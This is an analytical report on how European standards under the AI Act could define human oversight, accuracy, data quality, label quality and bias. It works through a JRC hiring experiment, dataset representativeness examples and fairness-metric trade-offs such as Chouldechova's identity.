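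How to test compliance is also disputed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments. According to the paper, a checklist is straightforward, but the list could grow indefinitely, from the skills an overseer needs to the longest shift they may work, and a system could pass without becoming any safer. An experiment tests more directly whether oversight works. For example, a provider could plant errors among the system's recommendations and count how many the overseers catch. But the count would depend on who took part, how tired they were and how many errors they expected, so a good result in the provider's office might not hold in the deployer's.

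### What happened when professionals oversaw an AI

A JRC experiment shows how inadequate a formal power to overrule an AI can be. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human overseers prevent an AI from discriminating in hiring and lending. The JRC published a fuller report in January 2025.

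The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train four models to predict who would do well, two for hiring and two for lending. The two "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The two "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and their predictions strongly favoured men and, to a somewhat lesser extent, Germans.

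That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. They saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade and could ignore the advice. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

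The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic models. The fair models reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Beforehand, 51% of participants had said that they favoured men and 60% that they favoured Germans, with Germans and Italians each leaning towards their compatriots. Having an AI did not change how much these preferences affected their choices.

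The JRC's policy laboratory reported in an earlier account of the project that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), so "as likely" need not mean "likely". This matters for a standard because the usual remedy for automation bias is to teach people to question the machine. Overseers in this experiment sometimes overruled a fair model to suit their own preferences, and training them to be more sceptical could make that worse.

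The set-up was also much simpler than a real personnel office. The stakes were a few euros, the applicants were strangers who had done some arithmetic, and no manager was waiting for a decision. Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that a real workplace might not improve matters. Participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Other arrangements may do better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, people and an algorithm working together produced the fairest candidate lists. An inspector who knows only that a human reviewer was present therefore knows little about the result.

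The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends treating oversight as a property of the whole organisation, by designing the AI fairly, monitoring the decisions people make with it, and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases. This is sensible, but only the first measure is clearly within the control of the provider, who has to meet the standard.

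### Why accuracy has no common pass mark

The same experiment also shows how a general accuracy threshold could go wrong. The generic models were right about 92% of the time for lending and 91% for hiring, while both fair models were right about 85% of the time. A standard requiring 90% accuracy would have passed the two models that used gender and nationality and failed the two that didn't. The figures are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers had too little data for a separate test set, as they acknowledge.

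An accuracy percentage also means little without a baseline. The researchers labelled the best 30% of applicants "yes" and the rest "no", so a program that rejected everybody would have been 70% accurate. If only 1% of applicants had been suitable, the same useless program would have been 99% accurate.

The harm done by each kind of error also varies with the use. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. At the door of an office with 50 visitors a day, that is about one mistake every 20 days, and a receptionist can sort it out. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, the system would flag 100 innocent people daily, perhaps to armed police. The same error rate might be acceptable at the office and intolerable at the station.

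Article 15 therefore sets no accuracy figure, but the provider must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the measures used. The drafts on computer vision and language processing follow the same approach. ETUC says the language draft defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on how to select, carry out and interpret them. A companion report covers how the diversity of languages and dialects affects each task. For example, a system tested only on standard German may do worse on Swiss German.

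Such standards specify how to measure accuracy but not how much accuracy is enough. They are still useful, because if two providers test their tools in the same way, a deployer can compare the tools and an authority can repeat the test. Over several years, the published results could also show what a competent provider can achieve. This would make more concrete the "state of the art" that providers must consider when deciding which risks are acceptable.

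Robustness, the ability to keep working under disturbance, is even harder to put into one number. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the word has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. For example, a CV-sorting tool should rank an applicant the same way if she changes the font, while a hospital's image-reading system has to cope with a new scanner. The Commission's request recognised that providers need a range of technical options to suit each system's purpose, but according to the paper, the planned standards are not yet that detailed. ISO and IEC are developing a standard on choosing and applying statistical methods to test neural networks, which would address part of this gap.

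### One standard for every sector?

Makers of medical devices and machinery have long argued that a general AI standard is the wrong place for such detail. A device maker already manages risks under ISO 14971, software under IEC 62304 and quality under ISO 13485, and an outside body often checks the results. If a general AI standard uses different terms or requires different tests, the maker has to run two processes or prove that one process satisfies both sets of requirements. Sector experts also know which errors matter. A radiologist, unlike a committee writing for every industry, can explain how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm. The Commission has shown some sympathy for this view. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical devices into Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

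Those who want common rules, including the JRC's experts, have a strong argument on fundamental rights. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, so a device that works worse for one ethnic group counts as a problem only if someone's health suffers. Common rules also help suppliers whose component goes into lifts, scanners and recruitment software, and authorities that would otherwise have to learn a new vocabulary for each. Many of the uses in Annex III also have no sector standards to fall back on. For example, no European committee has a body of safety standards for sorting CVs comparable to the one for lifts, which have had committees for decades.

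The two sides are closer than this suggests. The sentence in the draft risk management standard that requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels follows ISO 14971 almost word for word, so medical device makers already work under a general standard without such levels. The numerical limits come from standards for particular products. For example, ISO 81060-2 requires the average error of an automatic blood pressure monitor to be no more than 5 millimetres of mercury.

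Machine builders have gone furthest in combining general and specific standards. Their first tier, ISO 12100, sets out principles for all machines, the second covers safety features that many machines share, and the third covers single types, such as industrial robots. Where a standard for one type departs from the general ones, it takes precedence. Even the second tier includes numerical requirements. ISO 13849-1 grades safety controls from a to e according to how badly a machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the danger. At level d, a control must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

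This works because the number of dangerous failures per hour means much the same for a press as for a conveyor belt. AI systems have no such common unit for comparing harms like wrongly rejecting an applicant and wrongly identifying a suspect. But AI standards could be layered in the same way. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes that general standards set shared terms and principles for robustness, while domain-specific standards identify the risks and suitable practices.

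JTC 21 once planned something similar. The framework's original scope included a method for fitting requirements to particular domains, but the current scopes of Parts 1 to 4 omit it, and CEN-CENELEC describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". A table in the logging draft partly replaces the method by making requirements stricter as the possible harm gets worse. A general accuracy standard would need additional requirements written by people who know the use, and some sectors are better placed than others to write them. Healthcare has begun, with ISO and IEC members voting in early 2026 on a project to help health organisations deal with bias in AI. Portail Qualité's July list of major projects includes nothing comparable for recruiters or lenders.

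## When is a dataset good enough?

An accuracy score depends partly on which records are in the test. A CV-sorting tool that does well on graduates' CVs may do badly on CVs from people who left school at 16. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore covers three kinds of data: training data, from which a system learns; validation data, which developers use to compare and adjust versions; and testing data, which they keep back for a final check.

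Under paragraph 3, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing datasets must suit the system's intended purpose. They must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's first proposal in 2021 had required data to be complete and free of errors without qualification, a standard that hardly any large dataset meets. Legislators softened this, but the Commission's non-binding summary of the article still says "free of errors".

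For each of the four terms, a provider can count some things but has to decide others.

| Term | What a provider can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Whether a piece of information improves predictions; how old the records are and where they come from | Whether the system ought to use that information |
| Sufficiently representative | Each group's share and number of records; which situations appear | Which population and situations count, and how many records are enough |
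| Free of errors | Impossible or contradictory values; differences from a trusted source | Which source to trust, and which remaining errors matter |
| Complete | The share of expected values that are missing | Which values to expect |

### Relevant and complete

A provider can test whether information is statistically relevant by checking whether predictions get worse without it, but this doesn't settle whether the system should use it. In the JRC's hiring experiment, the models that used gender and nationality were more accurate than those without them, but an employer could hardly defend using either. Relevance also depends on place and time. Paragraph 4 requires datasets to take account of the setting in which the system will work, so a provider selling its tool in Portugal would need a good reason to rely on German CVs from 2010.

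The same data can have two correct completeness figures, even though completeness looks easier to measure because anyone can count blanks. ETSI's technical report *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives an example with five readings from a pump, each with five required values. Three of the 25 values are missing, so the data are 88% complete. But only two of the five readings have no gaps, so counting whole readings would give 40%.

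The result also depends on which values the provider expects. *Metric Hub* (2026) found that the background information in a medical dataset was only 37% complete, but didn't take this as a sign of poor data, because the list of 26 items it checked for was long and varied. Some blanks are correct, since a school-leaver, for example, has no previous employer to name. Counting blanks also can't reveal people who are missing altogether, such as applicants who gave up halfway through an online form.

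### Three meanings of "representative"

Representativeness is harder still, because people use the word for different things. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a review of research on medical data, divides it into variety, depth (which includes the size of the dataset and its coverage of relevant subsets) and the balance between outcomes. Three meanings matter most for Article 10:

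- **Matching shares.** If 2% of applicants belong to a minority, so do 2% of the records.
- **Covering situations.** The data include every relevant kind of person and case, such as career changers, part-time workers and people with foreign qualifications.
- **Having enough records.** Each group has enough records for the system to learn from and for the provider to measure how often it makes mistakes.

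A dataset can be good enough under one definition and not under another. ETSI applied its measures to a well-known set of US census records from 1994. The records include all five racial categories ETSI expected, so their coverage is 100%, but it would still be 100% if one category had only a single record. The coverage score also doesn't show that only about a third of the 32,561 records belong to women, because it measures coverage of race.

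ETSI also has a measure called "representation bias", which compares how often two groups get a good outcome. In the census data, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men earned more than $50,000, which gives a ratio of 0.36. This ratio describes incomes and would be the same whether women made up half of the records or a tenth, so a provider could not use it to show that a dataset matches the population.

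A dataset that matches each group's share of the population can contain too few records from a small group. Suppose a provider has 10,000 records that mirror a population with a 2% minority, and keeps a tenth of them for testing. Instead of mirroring the population, the provider could collect more records from the minority and fewer from everyone else. The table uses assumed error rates of 10% for minority applicants and 5% for the others.

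| | Mirrors the population | Oversamples the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Minority records | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Minority records in the test | 20 | 200 |
| Expected errors among them | 2 | 20 |
| Effect of one extra error on the minority's measured rate | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| Measured error rate for everyone together | 5.1% | 6.0% |

With 20 minority records in the test, chance could easily hide that the system is wrong twice as often for that group. Oversampling makes the difference much easier to see, but the dataset no longer matches the population, and its overall error rate of 6.0% overstates the population's. The provider can correct that figure by giving each minority record less weight. Copying the original 200 records ten times would not help, because the test would still involve the same few people. In training, extra minority records may reduce errors for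 that group, but they can also skew predictions that depend on how common the group is.

Article 10(3) offers a solution because it lets a provider meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. The provider could train on data that mirror the population and test on a second set with many more minority records. A standard that allows this would have to require the provider to state which meaning of "representative" each dataset is meant to meet. Otherwise the provider could choose whichever meaning its data happened to satisfy.

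A standard would also have to specify which population a dataset should represent. If 90% of an employer's past applicants were men, a dataset that mirrors them will be 10% women, while one that mirrors the local workforce might be about half women. Article 10(3) refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which supports using applicants as the reference population. But the mix of applicants may change, especially if the employer is using the tool to attract different people.

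Correcting one imbalance in a dataset can also affect another. *Metric Hub* reports that deliberately changing the mix of measuring devices in a medical dataset also changed the balance between diagnoses and the spread of ages. If a standard set separate limits for sex, age, region and equipment, a provider might therefore be unable to meet all of them with the records it has.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 measures

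ISO and IEC have tried to quantify data quality in the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its parts cover terms (Part 1), measures (Part 2), management (Part 3), processes such as labelling (Part 4) and oversight by an organisation's leaders (Part 5). A sixth part, on presenting the results visually, was at the ballot stage in February 2026, according to ETUC.

Part 2 is the most useful for Article 10(3). Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 data quality characteristics. Some, such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, apply to any data. Nine additional ones include balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. CEN-CENELEC adopted Part 2 unchanged as a European standard in May 2025, but this did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

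Most of the measures are simple fractions, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain. Three examples are:

- value completeness = values present ÷ values expected
- record completeness = records with no missing value ÷ all records
- syntactic accuracy = values in a valid form ÷ values that need a valid form

Under Part 2, an organisation selects the characteristics and measures that suit its purpose and sets its own acceptance criteria, which may be numbers or descriptions, so there is no fixed pass mark. This is reasonable in a document for everyone who works with data. A shop forecasting its sales may not mind that 5% of the values are missing, while a hospital calculating doses probably would. But it leaves an inspector with little to enforce. The objectives are also the organisation's own, which is the weakness that the JRC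 found in international AI standards generally.

Even the fractions are not fully defined. Jung and colleagues point out that the standard for syntactic accuracy gives no method for deciding whether a value is valid. They sorted the measures by what it takes to calculate them. A computer can calculate value completeness from the data alone, but for accuracy and relevance it also needs clean reference data or settings from an expert. The measure of representativeness needs expert judgement, so they concluded that nobody can currently automate it.

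They then wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested most of them by deliberately adding errors to data. In one test, they replaced half the values in each affected column of a hospital data table with other values from the same column. Syntactic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004, because the wrong values were still valid. A measure that used a language model to check whether each value made sense fell by 0.57. Another measure, which counts unique values, improved when the researchers added typing errors.

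This kind of test could be very useful to European drafters. The JRC wanted providers to prove that their quality measures work, and adding known errors does this in a way that an inspector can repeat. The same approach works for some aspects of representativeness. *Metric Hub* deliberately worsened the balance between men and women and confirmed that its measure of that balance fell.

A second experiment shows why a common pass mark for completeness would be risky. Jung and colleagues trained a model on 745,380 artificial patient records to predict who would fall. Every record had at least one missing value, so record completeness was zero. Yet when comparing a patient who had fallen with one who hadn't, the model gave the first a higher risk about 88% of the time. The figure dropped to 87% when the researchers corrupted 5% of the values in the affected columns, and to 78% when they corrupted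 half. They corrupted only the test records and left the outcomes correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system learns from bad data.

The research suggests that some errors matter little, which is relevant to what "to the best extent possible" should require. The researchers estimate that checking 41 million taxi records with the language model would take about two weeks, and each check costs money. A large company could afford that more easily than a start-up. Under the Commission's checklist, however, a standard's requirements should not depend on a provider's resources, so the drafters would have to specify which checks they expect from everyone.

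Removing every error could make the data less suitable. Real CVs contain spelling mistakes, and a tool trained only on corrected CVs may do badly on uncorrected ones. *Metric Hub* notes that very clean medical data can also be a disadvantage, because models need difficult examples to learn from. The provider should therefore correct a wrong date of birth in its records but leave an applicant's own spelling alone.

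### What the European documents add

JTC 21 has produced one document on data and is still drafting another. The first, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN/CLC/TR 18115, 2024), is a technical report that maps the relevant laws and standards and describes examples from Italy, Spain and the health sector. It contains no requirements, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

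The report usefully distinguishes qualities of individual values, such as accuracy, from qualities of a whole dataset, such as representativeness and balance. Every line in a collection of CVs can be true even if 98% of the CVs come from men, so checking the lines for accuracy would not reveal the imbalance.

The second document, draft prEN 18284, covers training, validation and testing data for any AI technology, according to the scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The four characteristics it measures correspond to the four terms in Article 10(3). The scope lists metrics and a methodology but no thresholds.

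The draft's outline from June 2025, which Davenport presented, shows where the draft may go further than the ISO/IEC series. It treats raw data and annotations (the labels people add) in separate clauses and covers a dataset from planning to retirement. It also has a clause on keeping testing data "semantically independent", which presumably means that a test shouldn't consist of training records in a slightly different form, such as a CV translated from German into French.

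By contrast, Part 3 of the international series sets management requirements but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, according to its scope on CEN-CENELEC's project page. prEN 18284 could fill this gap without setting a numerical limit for every sector. It could require the provider to set its acceptance criteria before measuring, report results for each relevant group, and show that its measures respond to known errors. Two providers with similar tools might still choose different limits, but an inspector could tell whether either had adjusted its limit to fit the data.

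### What makes a label correct?

Many systems learn from labels, the answers attached to the examples, such as "tumour" for a scan or "suitable" for a CV. Recital 67 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, confirms that the quality criteria apply to labels too.

ETSI measures label quality as the share of checked labels that are correct, meaning that they match a "gold standard" set by experts. In its example, people have drawn boxes around cars and pedestrians in images, and seven of ten labels pass. One of the three failures has the right category, pedestrian, but its box overlaps the experts' box by 0.88 and the rule requires 0.90. If the rule required only 0.85, the score would rise from 70% to 80% without any change to the data.

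The gold standard is uncertain when experts disagree. Suppose three recruiters judge 1,000 CVs and split two to one on 200 of them. If the majority decides the label, one recruiter disagrees with each of those 200 labels, which averages about 67 per recruiter, or 6.7% of all the labels. A tool that matched 95% of the labels would agree with the majority more often than the average recruiter does. That wouldn't prove that the tool judges people better, since the majority may be wrong.

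A provider could instead ask a senior expert to decide, wait for a later fact such as a biopsy result, or keep the split by recording that two in three said yes. Waiting is best where a later fact exists, but for many decisions none does. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, for example if all three recruiters undervalue applicants who took time off to raise children.

The problem is worse when the label is a past decision. A company that builds a hiring tool will often have records of whom it hired but not of who would have done the job well. The JRC's researchers avoided this by measuring how each applicant performed. An ordinary employer can't do this, because it never sees the work of people it rejected. If it labels past hires "suitable" and everyone else "unsuitable", the tool learns to repeat the recruiters' choices, including any discrimination. Checking the labels against personnel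 files would find no errors, because the files correctly record who got the job.

Article 10(2) addresses this better than the words "free of errors" do. It requires a provider to state its assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, so the provider would have to write down that it treats "hired" as "suitable". An inspector could then ask for evidence. The same paragraph requires particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as would happen if the tool's rejections became the next version's examples of unsuitable applicants.

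The rate of wrong labels found in a dataset depends heavily on the data and on the method of checking. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels, on average, were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. That average is weak evidence about a provider's own records. ETSI's more recent check of the US census data covered only 153 people, all with capital gains above $50,000. All of them had the label for a high income, so ETSI reported label consistency of 100%, but they made up fewer than one record in 200 and were the easiest to check. ETSI acknowledges that checking accuracy properly would often need an outside source such as tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

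An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a study by Chen and colleagues that found clear differences in label quality by gender and age in public datasets. If a minority makes up 2% of a population, an overall error rate of 3% could mean about 13% for the minority and 2.8% for everyone else. The overall rate alone would not reveal this, so requiring a rate for each group would be more useful than setting a low overall limit.

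### When the provider can't see the training data

A provider can examine its own data, but many providers now build on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained on vast amounts of text. The provider of a CV-sorting tool might write instructions for such a model and test the result without ever seeing the training data.

It is unclear how Article 10 applies to a system built on a general-purpose model. Paragraph 1 requires systems that involve training a model to be developed on datasets that meet the quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used". This could cover the general-purpose model's training data, or only the data that the system's provider itself uses, for instance to adapt and test the model. For systems that don't involve training, paragraph 6 applies the requirements only to testing data, but a general-purpose model was plainly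 trained, even if by someone else.

Companies that build on these models have an interest in the narrow reading, since few could satisfy the broad one. They also have a good argument from the text, because Article 10(3) ties the standard for data to the system's intended purpose, and the model's developer didn't collect billions of web pages to sort CVs. It makes little sense to ask whether those pages are representative of job applicants.

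A critic could reply that the narrow reading rewards providers for knowing less about their training data. A provider that trained its own model would have to examine the data for bias, while a competitor could avoid that work by buying a model from a company that discloses little. The competitor would still have to test its system, but a test covers only the groups and situations its designers thought to include.

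Article 53 of the Act partly closes this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them certain documentation, including the type and origin of the training data and how the developers selected and prepared that data. Many open-source models are exempt. A provider also can't use a description of the data to count how many records concern women or to look for wrong labels.

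JTC 21's drafters can't easily leave the matter out, since prEN 18284 is supposed to work with any AI technology, but the June 2025 outline had no separate clause on it. The drafters could concentrate on what the finished system does. ISO and IEC are taking a related approach for generative AI and, according to Portail Qualité, are preparing guidance on the quality of its output as ISO/IEC 25590.

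Testing the output is also harder when the training data is hidden. If a provider tests its tool on CVs from the internet, the model may already have learned from them, in which case the result will look better than it should. Without access to the training data, the provider can't check whether this has happened. It could instead test the tool on CVs that have never been public, or write new ones, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

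The narrow reading seems more workable, provided that a standard attaches conditions to it. Article 10(2) already requires providers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and to say how they can address them. A drafter could treat unknown training data as such a gap and demand wider testing from providers that know less about their model. Providers would then have a reason to prefer suppliers that disclose more, though a small company may have few suppliers to choose from and little power to negotiate.

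## Which measure of bias should a system have to pass?

Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers to examine their datasets for possible biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the ones they find. It doesn't define bias or name a way to measure it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls this gap critical. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's results across groups of people. A system can easily pass one and fail another.

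### Three things people call bias

"Bias" can mean a statistical difference between groups, a wrong done to a person, or discrimination that the law forbids. These often occur together, but not always. Software that invites far more women than men to breast cancer screening produces a large statistical difference between the sexes but wrongs nobody. A CV-sorting tool that can't read two-column CVs wrongs the people who use that layout, but page layout is not a protected characteristic (a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or disability on which the law forbids discrimination). A tool that selects as many women as men still discriminates unlawfully if it rejects a woman because she is pregnant.

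A recent dispute about Facebook shows that people can agree on a statistic and still disagree about whether it shows discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the Dutch and French equality authorities both found the system discriminatory in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that it uses algorithms to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

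The AI Act text that Davenport quotes in his slides requires providers to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A provider therefore has to find statistical differences and then judge how they will affect people. It has to consider even differences that aren't illegal, since a skin cancer detector that misses more tumours on dark skin endangers health whether or not a court would find it discriminatory.

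### Four metrics and one hiring tool

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs through a CV-sorting tool (an example from Napolitano, with ten times as many applicants). In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 200 are. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore selects 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group A, and 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group B.

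| Metric | What has to be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45% | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% |
| Equal true-positive rates ("equal opportunity") | Share of qualified people selected | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Equal false-positive rates ("predictive equality") | Share of unqualified people selected | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
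| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 400 ÷ 450 = 89% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |

The tool is perfectly fair by two of these metrics and very unfair by the other two.

Each metric has its merits. Equal true-positive rates protect qualified applicants, who have the strongest claim to an interview. Equal false-positive rates matter most when selection does harm, as in a fraud investigation, where the false positives are innocent people. Predictive parity matters to whoever acts on the results. A recruiter who finds that one in three people selected from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A, may start to discount the tool's recommendations for group B.

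Demographic parity is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on knowing who is qualified, although it looks crude because a provider could achieve it by adding people from group B at random. Records of who is qualified may be wrong. Suppose past recruiters undervalued group B, so that 100 people recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified, and the tool selects 10% of them, the same share as for everyone else recorded as unqualified. It then selects 170 of the 300 qualified people in group B, or 57%, but the provider would still measure 80% and report that the groups were equal.

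### Why the results can't all be equal

Simple arithmetic prevents the tool from satisfying all four metrics. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that is qualified, and let TPR and FPR be the true-positive and false-positive rates. In a group of N people, the tool selects N × p × TPR qualified applicants and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones. Precision depends on the ratio between these two numbers:

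(1 − precision) ÷ precision = [(1 − p) × FPR] ÷ [p × TPR]

Rearranging gives the identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

The term p ÷ (1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate in group B must be a quarter of group A's. To reach 89% precision in group B while finding 80% of the qualified people, the tool could wrongly select only 20 of the 800 unqualified ones, or 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

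The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never selects an unqualified person, because precision is then 100% in both groups.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such a rating reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, and the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A program whose higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable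 for both groups was therefore bound to have unequal error rates unless it was far more accurate.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for systems that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that of the people given a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% are.
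- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

The hiring example shows why these conflict. Let x be the average score of qualified people in both groups, and y the average score of unqualified people in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so 500x + 500y = 500 in group A and 200x + 800y = 200 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool is always certain and always right. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and an imperfect tool could satisfy both. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the theorem's only two exceptions.

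Neither result mentions demographic parity, but a similar formula covers it:

selection rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If error rates are equal across groups but base rates differ, selection rates can be equal only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Qualified and unqualified applicants would then have the same chance of being selected, as they would if the employer chose at random.

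### How much the theorems settle

The theorems show that somebody has to choose between the metrics whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but they don't show which metric to choose. They also take the labels as given, so a difference in base rates may reflect the applicants themselves or how earlier recruiters treated them. The theorems concern exact equality, which no regulator is likely to demand.

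Andrew Bell and colleagues developed this last point in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They showed that if a small difference between groups is allowed, many models can satisfy three supposedly incompatible conditions at once: similar false-negative rates, false-positive rates and precision. They found such models for five real datasets, and the approach worked even where base rates differed moderately.

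Variations on the hiring example show when this is likely to work. The tool finds 80% of qualified applicants in both groups throughout.

| Case (A / B) | Base rates | False-positive rates | Precision | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 50% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% | 45% / 24% |
| Closer base rates | 50% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 84% | 45% / 38% |
| Fewer wrong selections | 50% / 20% | 5% / 2% | 94% / 91% | 43% / 18% |

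With a tolerance of five percentage points, the original tool fails on precision by a wide margin. It would pass on precision and both error rates if the groups' base rates were closer or if it made fewer mistakes. But it would fail on selection rates in every case, and the more accurate tool would fail by the most. These results fit a second theorem by Kleinberg and his co-authors, who proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

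A provider may also settle for equality on one metric, often with little loss of accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani studied systems that choose whom to help, or which cases to examine, in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They found that they could make true-positive rates more equal with hardly any loss of accuracy. These projects had a limited number of places to fill, and accuracy may fall more in other uses.

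The impossibility results are therefore a weaker excuse for the drafters of a standard than they first appear. Although a standard can't sensibly require equality on all four metrics, it could require providers to report all four, keep some within a tolerance, and explain any large gap that remains.

### What the draft European standard requires

Equality bodies are public institutions that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination. Equinet, their European network, devotes a section of its guide *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) to whether standards will decide when AI is too biased. The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, leaves most of that decision to the provider but sets rules for how the provider makes it.

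The drafters began work in November 2024. They evidently found it hard to choose metrics, because the clause on measures of bias was marked "help welcomed" in the outline Davenport presented in June 2025. The draft reached public enquiry in October 2026, according to Napolitano, and the German edition is dated November. If the draft progresses at the same pace as the quality management standard, the Commission would cite it in about September or October 2027, only a couple of months before the Annex III rules begin to apply.

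The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every metric at once. As Napolitano describes it, the provider of a CV-sorting tool would have to do roughly the following:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic and social origin, language, religion, property, disability, age and sexual orientation.
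2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice. If the risk is that the tool overlooks qualified women, the true-positive rate would be an obvious candidate.
3. Fix the tolerance, such as five percentage points, before testing.
4. Test the data and the tool's output. The draft recommends testing real-world outcomes too, but doesn't require it.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

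Article 21's list of groups is broad. It includes "property" and "social origin", which would lead a provider to ask whether its tool marks down people from poor districts. Many companies might not think to check this. The list also begins with "such as", so a provider can't assume it is complete.

Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from measuring a gap of eight points and then declaring that ten is acceptable. This safeguard is imperfect because developers test their systems constantly and will usually know roughly how large the gap is before the official test. An inspector would need to see when the provider set the tolerance and what it already knew about the gap.

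Napolitano also reports that a system has to be shown to be acceptable, rather than presumed so. In an ordinary statistical test, a provider that tests few people will probably find no significant difference between groups and can announce that it found no bias. If the provider instead has to show that the gap is within its tolerance, testing few people makes that harder. Even for the hiring tool above, with 2,000 applicants and measured true-positive rates of exactly 80% in both groups, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.6 points either way, so the test could not rule out a true gap of more than five points.

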